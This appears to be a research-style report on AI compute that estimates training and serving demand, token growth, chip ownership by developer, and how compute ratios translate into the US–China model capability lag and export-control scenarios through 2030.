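DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger version of this Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 49 billion active weights and was initially trained on 33 trillion tokens. That training therefore took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. This is three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 used about a year and a half earlier, so the compute for DeepSeek's models grew about twofold a year, at most half the rate for the largest models.

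Even so, this run would not have strained DeepSeek's hardware. The company could repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's initial training in 11 days on the 35,000 B300-equivalents that Pilz and Khan expect it to have, assuming they ran at 13 percent of their rated speed, the share that Beam achieved. Even at a developer as short of chips as DeepSeek, most compute goes to other work.

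## How fast is the compute needed to serve models and run research growing?

Compute for serving seems to be growing about as fast as compute for training, which has grown four- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's spending on serving roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, and outside developers' use of Google's models, measured in tokens, grew about 4.5-fold in the year to September 2026. These figures are weaker evidence than those for training, because serving is continuous while a training run has a definite size. Leading developers also don't publish how much compute serving takes, so outsiders have to infer it from money, electricity or tokens.

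### From users to chips

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active weight for each token it reads or writes, a third of what training takes per token. Comparing each token with earlier ones takes some extra arithmetic, which becomes substantial in very long conversations.

Arithmetic is the main demand on chips when they process a prompt, and reading memory is usually the main demand when they generate an answer. The amount they read per token depends on how many users they serve at once. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, all active and stored at 8 bits, and each conversation has 2 gigabytes of stored data. To generate one token for each of N users, the chips read the 100 gigabytes of weights once, plus 2 gigabytes per user. They therefore read 100/N + 2 gigabytes per token, which is 102 for one user, 4 for 50 users and 2.2 for 500. Serving more users together greatly reduces the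 reading per token at first, but the reductions get smaller as the amount approaches 2 gigabytes. If each conversation's data grows to 20 gigabytes, the chips read 22 gigabytes per token even with 50 users.

Agents are models that carry out a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. An agent that works for hours builds up a very long conversation, so each of its tokens can take several times as much compute as a chatbot's.

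The table below shows estimates of how many chips a chatbot would need to serve 1.2 billion users a week, the number OpenAI reported in September 2026.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | Published |
| Requests per user per day | 5 | Assumed |
| Prompt tokens per request | 2,000 | Assumed |
| Answer tokens per request, including hidden reasoning | 1,000 | Assumed |
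| Active weights | 100 billion | Assumed |
| Arithmetic per token | 200 billion FLOP | 2 FLOP × active weights |
| H100's rated speed at 8 bits | 1,979 trillion FLOP per second | Published |
| Utilisation while processing prompts | 40% | Assumed |
| Utilisation while generating answers | 5% | Assumed |
| H100s needed for prompts | 35,000 | Calculated |
| H100s needed for answers | 140,000 | Calculated |

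The users send 6 billion requests a day, which contain 12 trillion prompt tokens and produce 6 trillion answer tokens. The answers have half as many tokens as the prompts but need four times as many chips, because utilisation is much lower when generating them. The assumed 5 percent utilisation is realistic, since the two text-generation speeds that Zuo and colleagues measured on Huawei's system are about 3 and 10 percent of the chips' rated speed.

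The total is 175,000 H100s, or 350,000 if the busiest hours need twice the average. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving and research in 2025, which would put about 870,000 H100-equivalents on serving at the end of the year. The higher figure could be due to agents, images and video, or to larger models than the example assumes. Doubling the active weights would double the number of chips needed.

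Answer length matters just as much. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000, the answers alone would need 1.4 million H100s on average. Agents have a similar effect. If one user in twenty also gave an agent a daily job requiring 100,000 output tokens, those jobs would need at least as many chips as all the chatbot's answers.

### More users, and far more tokens per user

User numbers are growing fast, but not nearly fast enough to explain the growth in tokens. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu, so OpenAI's audience grew by at most half in about a year to reach 1.2 billion. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up 54 percent in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google counts monthly users and OpenAI weekly ones, so the two totals aren't comparable.

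Much of the remaining growth comes from the long calculations of reasoning models and from agents. The best public data on agents cover Codex, OpenAI's tool for programming and other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that Codex's active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold.

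The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. OpenAI's staff have easy access to the tools and work for the company that sells them, so they are probably well ahead of the typical office worker.

### Is token use growing exponentially?

Growth is exponential if a quantity increases by the same factor in every equal period. Google's figures for its API, which other companies use to build Google's models into their software, fit this pattern well.

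| Quarter | Google API tokens per minute | Growth since previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | over 10 billion | 43% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16 billion | 60% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 22 billion | 38% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly 32 billion | 45% |

The growth rates, calculated from Rijo's rounded figures, vary but don't trend downward, and the number of tokens added each quarter has more than tripled. However, the record is short, with only five data points from one company.

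Google also publishes a total for all its products, which reached 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in autumn 2025. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objected that this mostly reflects computing effort rather than real use, and that growth had already slowed. The total still more than doubled, to over 3.2 quadrillion a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The objection about real use is a good one for measuring how useful AI is, but it matters less for estimating compute, since chips have to process wasted tokens too.

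In China, daily token use rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official data reported by Global Times (2026). Much of this increase came from a very low base. Use rose 100-fold during 2025, from just over 1 trillion tokens a day to 100 trillion, and then by 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026. At that quarterly rate, use would grow 3.8-fold in a year, a little less than Google's growth over the past year.

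The Chinese figures for 2025 don't fit the exponential growth that officials described. China used 21.1 quadrillion tokens that year, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). If daily use had risen from 1 trillion to 100 trillion tokens by a constant factor each month, the total would have been only about 8 quadrillion, and even a constant daily increase would have produced only about 18 quadrillion. So either most of the increase came early in the year and growth then slowed, or the annual total includes tokens that the daily figures leave out.

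There is also no newer figure to settle the matter. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports that a deputy head of a government research academy was still citing the March number in July. Chinese officials also have some interest in large totals. The head of the National Data Administration has promoted tokens as a "settlement unit" for AI services, according to Fortune (2026).

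At 140 trillion tokens a day, China was processing about 4.3 quadrillion a month, more than Google's 3.2 quadrillion. But a token from a small model takes far less arithmetic than one from a large model, so China may not have been using more compute than Google. If the average Chinese token came from a model with 37 billion active weights, like DeepSeek-R1, and the chips ran at 10 to 20 percent of their rated speed, China would have needed only 300,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents to process all its tokens. That is a sixth to a third of the official count of China's AI compute at about that time.

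The same caution applies to data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Yang reports in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* that Chinese models overtook American ones in weekly tokens on OpenRouter in March 2026. The data leaves out requests that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It also counts tokens by the model's country of origin, even though the model may run on American chips.

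### Why cheaper tokens haven't reduced the need for chips

Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Part of the fall comes from smaller models, better software and faster chips, which reduce the chip time each answer needs. Developers may also be accepting lower profit margins, which would cut prices without freeing up any chips.

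Total compute still rises if use grows by a larger factor than compute per token falls. If a developer cuts compute per token to a tenth and customers respond by using 30 times as many tokens, the developer needs three times as many chips.

Customers respond this strongly partly because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Few people would have paid for an AI agent to spend hours on a routine job at 2023 prices. Customers also tend to move to the newest models instead of buying last year's quality at a lower price. If a new model costs the same per token but uses ten times as many tokens per answer, each answer costs ten times as much.

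The chip market in early 2026 suggests that demand was growing faster than efficiency and new supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in the first months of the year. During the first quarter, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. Its compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion to $6 billion in the following quarter.

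### The world's stock and who uses it

The world's stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. The stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents. If it grows 2.65- to 3-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's estimates of recent sales and its outlook for the year, it will reach 53 to 60 million by the end of the year.

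*The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives a slightly higher total of 21.3 million for the end of 2025, up from 2.5 million in the first quarter of 2024. The extra million or so is probably the Oracle chips that Epoch AI had counted twice. Cuofano says the increase took eight quarters, which would mean 2.9-fold growth a year, but those dates are seven quarters apart, so the rate is 3.4-fold a year.

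AI computing power has grown faster than some bold forecasts assumed. *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, projected in 2025 that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents that spring to 100 million by the end of 2027. At that rate, it would have reached about 18 million by the end of 2025.

American hyperscalers own most of these chips, but the companies that build leading models use only a minority of them.

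| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the 16 million probably operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
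| Everyone else | 9.9 million | – | 62% |

The developers' figures come from Epoch AI. The 16 million figure assumes that buyers take one quarter to install new chips. If they take two quarters, only about 12 million were operating and OpenAI had almost 15 percent of them, so Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent.

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable in the table, apart perhaps from SpaceXAI's, because OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. That capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives almost the same number, 1.64 million. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much rougher because both labs share their parent companies' chips with other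 businesses, and Epoch AI had to guess the split.

Those other businesses account for much of the last row. Around half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud division, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Gemini for companies. Meta uses perhaps half its chips to choose the posts and ads people see. Smaller developers, image and video models, and companies serving open models also use compute, but Epoch AI doesn't divide the remainder among them.

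This large remainder has let OpenAI and Anthropic grow faster than the world's stock. In a simple example from Epoch AI, the two start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. Continued fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

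### Training runs, experiments and serving

OpenAI is the only leading developer with a usable public breakdown of its compute spending, and even that comes from press reports and Epoch AI's estimates.

| OpenAI's spending on compute | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | about $5 billion | about $8 billion | 1.6 times |
| Serving | about $2 billion | about $8 billion | 4 times |
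| Total | about $7 billion | about $16 billion | 2.3 times |

The 2024 split comes from Epoch AI, as summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI OpenAI compute spend*. Compute became cheaper in 2025, so a fourfold increase in spending on serving probably bought about five times as much compute. These spending figures are the most direct evidence of how fast serving is growing, but they cover only two years at one company. They also leave out most of the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's total.

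Final training runs took only a small part of OpenAI's research budget. Most of it went to experiments and unreleased models. Researchers test many ideas on smaller models before a large run, and some of the larger attempts fail. GPT-4.5's initial training cost about $200 million, only 4 percent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Comparing only the largest training runs therefore leaves out most of the compute that goes into making a model.

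Other developers divide their compute differently. Anthropic used most of its compute for research and training in 2025, while OpenAI used about half. SemiAnalysis estimated that Google DeepMind's training, presumably including experiments, took about 40 percent of Google's total compute.

Research and serving are also becoming harder to tell apart, because researchers now hand much of their work to agents. Running these agents is technically serving, since they use finished models, but the purpose is research. OpenAI values this use at the list prices an outside customer would pay. The median researcher's use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August, according to Willison's (2026) description of a chart in the company's September report. The median was $2,400 a day in OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). The heaviest users reached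 $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

At a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour, $2,400 would pay for 50 H100s for 24 hours. The actual number of H100s is probably lower, since OpenAI's list prices include its profit margin.

Agents still accounted for a small part of OpenAI's compute at that level. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers and each used the median amount every day, their use would cost $1.75 billion a year at list prices, or 3.5 percent of the $50 billion the company planned to spend on compute in 2026. The heaviest users raise the average above the median, but that alone is unlikely to make agents the main use of OpenAI's chips.

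In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a trend to the researchers' use, and the rise from $600 to $2,400 in two to three months roughly matches it. If use doubled every month for four more months, the total in the example would grow from 3.5 percent of the compute budget to 56 percent. OpenAI would have to slow that growth, make its agents much cheaper to run, or take chips away from its customers and its other research.

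## How far behind does a smaller share of compute leave a developer?

A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute should trail by about 11 months, if both keep growing at recent rates and both can use the same methods. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American models by less than this, an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and most estimates for 2026 are between four and eight months.

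### Turning a ratio into a delay

Suppose the leader can carry out a training run of size C today. The follower has 1/R as much compute, so its largest run is C/R. If its compute grows by a factor of g each year, its largest run after t years is (C/R) × gᵗ. That equals C when gᵗ = R, so the delay in years is:

t = ln R / ln g

The largest training runs have grown about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches a given run size 1.6 years after the leader, and a developer with a fiftieth reaches it 2.7 years after.

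Matching the leader's ability takes less time than matching its run size, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of s each year, the follower catches up when (C/R) × gᵗ = C/sᵗ, which gives:

t = ln R / ln (g × s)

With s at 3, the delays shrink to 0.9 years for a tenth of the compute and 1.5 years for a fiftieth.

The formula uses the logarithm of R, so even large errors in the compute estimates change the delay only modestly. Each doubling of the ratio adds 3.3 months, whether from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. Pilz and Khan's 80 percent interval for the ratio between the largest American and Chinese developers runs from 6 to 18. That threefold range changes the delay only from 8.5 to 14 months.

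### How fast does the required compute fall?

The efficiency rate s is much less certain, as Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 6 suggests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 with a different method, which took the fall in the price of running open models and removed the part due to cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as guessing about 4.

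Other estimates are far higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers a tenfold yearly fall possible, but warns that changing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate nearly tenfold. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It tracks the least compute any model has so far needed to reach each level of ability, and finds that this amount halves every two months.

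| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Delay with 1/5 of the leader's compute | With 1/10 | With 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 19 months | 33 months |
| 2-fold | 9 months | 13 months | 22 months |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 11 months | 19 months |
| 6-fold | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 5 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |

MIRI's measure is in some ways the right one here, since a follower is trying to reach a level that another developer has already reached. But it probably includes the benefit of learning from the leader's models. Epoch AI also thinks most of the progress may come from better training data, which can include text written by stronger models. Anyone who uses a high efficiency rate and then adds copying as a separate explanation may be counting copying twice.

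### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that both developers' compute grows equally fast. The compute used to pretrain DeepSeek's main models grew only about twofold a year between V3 and V4. A developer growing at that rate, with a tenth of the leader's compute, would need 15 months instead of 11 to reach the leader's present ability, and the leader would be further ahead by then.

It also assumes that both developers put the same fraction of their compute into one training run. If the follower uses twice the leader's fraction, the effective ratio halves and the delay falls by 3.3 months.

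The assumption that methods spread freely is the hardest to check. Even a published method may help a smaller developer less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured efficiency gains appear only as training runs get larger. It attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two such changes: the switch to the transformer design used in today's language models and a better balance between model size and training data.

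In the extreme case, efficiency depends only on the size of the training run and does not improve with time alone. The follower must then match the leader's run size to match its ability, and the delay goes back to 1.6 years. Chinese developers' results are hard to reconcile with this case.

### The measured lag

Researchers measure the lag by finding how long ago the leading country's best model was only as good as the follower's best model is now. To compare models that took different tests, they often use a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). They then choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

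Epoch AI's capabilities index works in a similar way. By this measure, an American developer has had the best model at every point since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 appeared to match American models that were only two months old. CAISI's result is probably the better guide, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and two of them aren't public.

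The choice of test matters so much because top models get nearly everything right on the easier tests. On three mathematics tests, V4 scored 96 to 97 percent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

Small percentage gaps can be consistent with a lag of many months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) cites Stanford's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. Converting these gaps into months requires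 knowing how fast scores on the same tests were rising.

Two later government studies measured the gap in time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covered only hacking and related skills, found a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

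Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July, was the hardest model to place. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 was less than two months behind on the index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and, using preliminary results, about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives most of its weight to coding and agent tasks, where K3 is strong.

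| Chinese models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at each date, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | UK AISI's cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |

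Epoch AI has also reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same number from Mozilla. Epoch AI's figure looks low next to its own scores, which show an average gap of 8 points. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so that gap would equal a lag of about seven months.

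The gap seems to have widened again in the autumn. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. That would be longer than the 2026 measurements in the table, but within the range since 2023 and below the 11 months that the formula gives for a tenfold ratio.

By 8 December, no Chinese model was in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best one, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was 4 points. Part of the increase is due to a new version of the index, which gives more weight to private questions and complex agent tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in just over a month, as American companies released new models.

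### Why the lag is shorter than the formula gives

Pilz and Khan expect DeepSeek to have about a fiftieth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2026. At that ratio, the formula gives a delay of 19 months, but CAISI measured a delay of eight months.

One reason is that DeepSeek concentrates its compute. The initial training of V4-Pro used about a seventh of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. OpenAI had presumably trained a larger model by the time V4 came out. If OpenAI's training runs grew at the usual rate of 4.2 times a year, they were by then about 18 times the size of DeepSeek's, and the formula gives a lag of 14 months. Concentration would then explain about half of the difference between 19 months and eight.

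To explain the rest, DeepSeek must have used its compute more efficiently than the formula assumes. It matched GPT-5 eight months later with a seventh of the compute, equivalent to an 18-fold fall in the compute needed over a year. But Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute "speculative". If GPT-5 used a third as much compute as estimated, the yearly fall would be only 3.4-fold, in line with the usual estimates. If it used three times as much, the fall would be about 90-fold.

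China as a whole hasn't concentrated its compute in the same way. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three American leaders. Even Seed, which has far more compute than DeepSeek, would have only about a sixth of the total compute that Pilz and Khan estimate for Chinese users.

Methods also spread quickly. The AI Futures Project says competitors can learn by reading published papers, using a rival's model and hiring its researchers. Chinese developers learn from one another too. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a House committee in April, said that Z.ai had adopted DeepSeek's technique of comparing each token with fewer earlier ones, which saves compute and memory.

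The most disputed explanation is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported large campaigns to collect their models' outputs, and Anthropic attributed some to Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) single out distillation among the ways Chinese models draw on American ones, because it may matter a great deal and should be easier to prevent than some of the others. Chan thinks there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model, and that Chinese developers' published research shows real innovation.

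Kimi K3's uneven results fit the distillation theory but don't prove it. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of text models in July. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best recent models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a cause. A simpler possibility is that Moonshot put less effort into cyber skills than into coding.

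scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for an unnatural speed-up in Chinese progress. The leading Chinese developers did begin to improve faster than American ones between August and October 2025. But scaling01 doesn't consider this good evidence, since catching up is easier than leading and the comparison used the two fastest-growing Chinese developers.

Efficient design also helps developers with less compute. Many Chinese models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and some store their weights at 4 bits. In mid-2025 Alibaba and OpenAI each released an open model trained with slightly under 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba's model scored about 5 points higher on Epoch AI's index, equal to four months of progress at the frontier, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

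The AI Futures Project doubts that China leads in efficiency. It argues that DeepSeek's success with its R1 model in early 2025 depended on a large stock of chips bought before export controls took hold, and that Western models of the time probably offered better performance for their price. More recent evidence is mixed. In CAISI's tests, V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Huxiu reports that by December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost five times as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and scored 15 points lower.

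Some of the apparent catching up may come from American developers holding models back. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of the Mythos Preview model six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. The lag between public releases leaves out that time, and it is also a poor guide to how long the follower needs to match the leader's newest model. scaling01 expected Moonshot and Z.ai to match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after its announcement.

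### Why a fivefold advantage might be worth only months

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, the United States has five times China's compute but leads by only three to six months through 2028. In the scenario, China pools two thirds of its compute in one national project, which then has 10 percent of the world total. American compute stays divided among companies, and the largest American project has 15 to 20 percent. That project therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China's, rather than five times as much.

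If efficiency doesn't improve, the delay formula gives 3.4 to 5.8 months for those ratios, very close to the scenario's lead. The match may be a coincidence, since the AI Futures Project doesn't derive its forecast this way. If efficiency triples each year, the formula gives two to three months.

As far as outsiders can tell, China has not created such a project, and the measured lag has mostly been at or above the top of the forecast range. Without pooling, a ratio of 5 gives a lag of 7.6 months, close to the average for 2023 to 2025.

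The AI Futures Project also thinks China could not make up for its shortage of chips with more researchers, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, multiplying the number of top-level researchers by 1,000 while holding compute constant speeds up progress only 25-fold, so a country with two to four times as many researchers would gain very little. This conclusion depends on the model, but OpenAI's budget supports it, since the company spends about six times as much on compute as on staff.

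### Serving and experiments

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher at RAND, argued in an April 2025 essay (RAND's version is *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, 2025) that comparing the best models misses the main effect of a compute shortage. He compares compute to production lines. A company with fewer lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many units or try as many designs. Similarly, a Chinese developer can find enough chips for one important training run and still be short of them for everything else.

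By the delay formula, a tenfold compute disadvantage puts a developer about 11 months behind in ability, but the developer can also run only a tenth as many copies of an equally demanding model. If the disadvantage doubles, the delay grows by 3.3 months and the number of copies halves. Heim thinks of these copies as "virtual employees" and expects the country that can run more of them to gain more from AI across its economy.

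His forecast that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025 was wrong by Epoch AI's index, but that does little to weaken an argument about total capacity. A stronger objection is that he expected limited compute to restrict the number of leading Chinese companies, whereas Gul's account suggests that China has more strong developers than the United States. However, each Chinese developer has less compute, and none has led Epoch AI's index.

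Serving capacity also increasingly affects how fast a developer can improve its models. According to Huxiu, agents at OpenAI now do 5.7 working days of work per day for the average researcher, up from half a working day. A developer that can't spare the chips to run agents this much may lose more time than the formula suggests, because its research slows as well as its service to customers.

Chan says Chinese developers have worked so hard on efficiency largely because they lack compute. He attributes the shortage to a lack of money as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American hyperscalers planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Extra chips would help Chinese start-ups only if they could pay for them.

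## Will China's share rise or fall by 2030?

China's share could rise or fall by 2030. Pilz and Khan's figures imply that Chinese firms will have about 14 percent as much compute as the United States at the end of 2026. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, that figure ranges from 6 to 33 percent.

The ratio of Chinese to American compute rises in any year when China's grows by a larger factor, and small differences in growth compound. Suppose American compute doubles every year until 2030 and China starts with 12 percent as much. China would end with 18 percent as much as the United States if its compute grew 2.2-fold a year, and 8 percent if it grew 1.8-fold.

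Apart from China's own chip production, these growth rates depend mostly on chip exports, investment, electricity and how long American growth can last.

### Chip exports

In October 2025 the Institute for Progress modelled what would happen if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, which has half the performance of a B300. The model covers only chips made in 2026. The institute assumed that American companies would make 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Chinese companies 167,000. It also assumed that the United States would get 75 percent of the American chips that don't go to China, and that its partners would get the rest.

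| Scenario for 2026 | China gets (million B300-equivalents) | US gets (million B300-equivalents) | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0.17 | 5.17 | 31 times |
| No exports, 4% of American output smuggled | 0.44 | 5.17 | 11.7 times |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.30 | 5.17 | 4.0 times |

The ratios come from the Institute for Progress, and the amounts are recalculated from its assumptions. In the institute's most extreme scenario, every American chip company sells comparable chips to China, and China gets 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States.

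Chinese production is so small in this model that smuggling 4 percent of American output cuts the US advantage by almost two thirds. The table also assumes that chipmakers can make extra chips for China. If they can't, each chip sold to China is one fewer for other customers, and the advantage in the last row falls from 4.0 to about 3.3.

In December 2025 the Institute for Progress repeated the analysis for Nvidia's H200. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the US advantage from 21 times to between 1.3 and 4.0 times at 8-bit precision, and from 49 times to between 2.1 and 6.7 times at 4-bit precision, depending on Chinese demand. The report's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2 rather than 1.3.

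H200s reduce the American lead less than B30As would because they are worse value. For 8-bit training, a dollar spent on an H200 cluster buys about 70 percent as much compute as a dollar spent on B300s. The model assumes the Chinese government would cover part of the difference with up to $15 billion in subsidies.

According to McGuire, if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would acquire more compute that year than it could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating when he wrote.

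### Which assumptions have failed

Sales on that scale didn't happen, largely because China's government didn't allow them. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August. Each company was reportedly allowed no more than 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November, hundreds of thousands of H200s sat unused in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved their import, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026).

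Both sources had expected Beijing to be much keener to import chips. McGuire called its refusal to import the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The Institute for Progress expected import limits to end soon or shrink, unless Beijing was willing to fall further behind.

They were partly right, since Beijing did relax its position in the summer. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. But the government has accepted a larger shortage of compute than either source expected.

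Other assumptions have held up better. Chinese production in 2026 was well above the forecast, but so was American production. With Epoch AI's newer estimates for both sides, the 8-bit advantage without exports is 19 to 23 times, close to the original 21. The assumption that smuggled chips equal 4% of American output also looks reasonable. That share is about 276,000 B300-equivalents, and trade data from Nanos and colleagues suggest up to 220,000 were smuggled in 2026.

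The second row of the table is therefore closest to what happened in 2026, although China also received some legal imports. None of these scenarios counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. That is nine times the $18 billion a year that Alibaba plans to spend, based on figures in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026).

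McGuire reports a similar ratio for the industry. In late 2025, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. If the ratio in 2026 is between seven and nine, the Chinese companies are spending roughly $70 billion to $95 billion.

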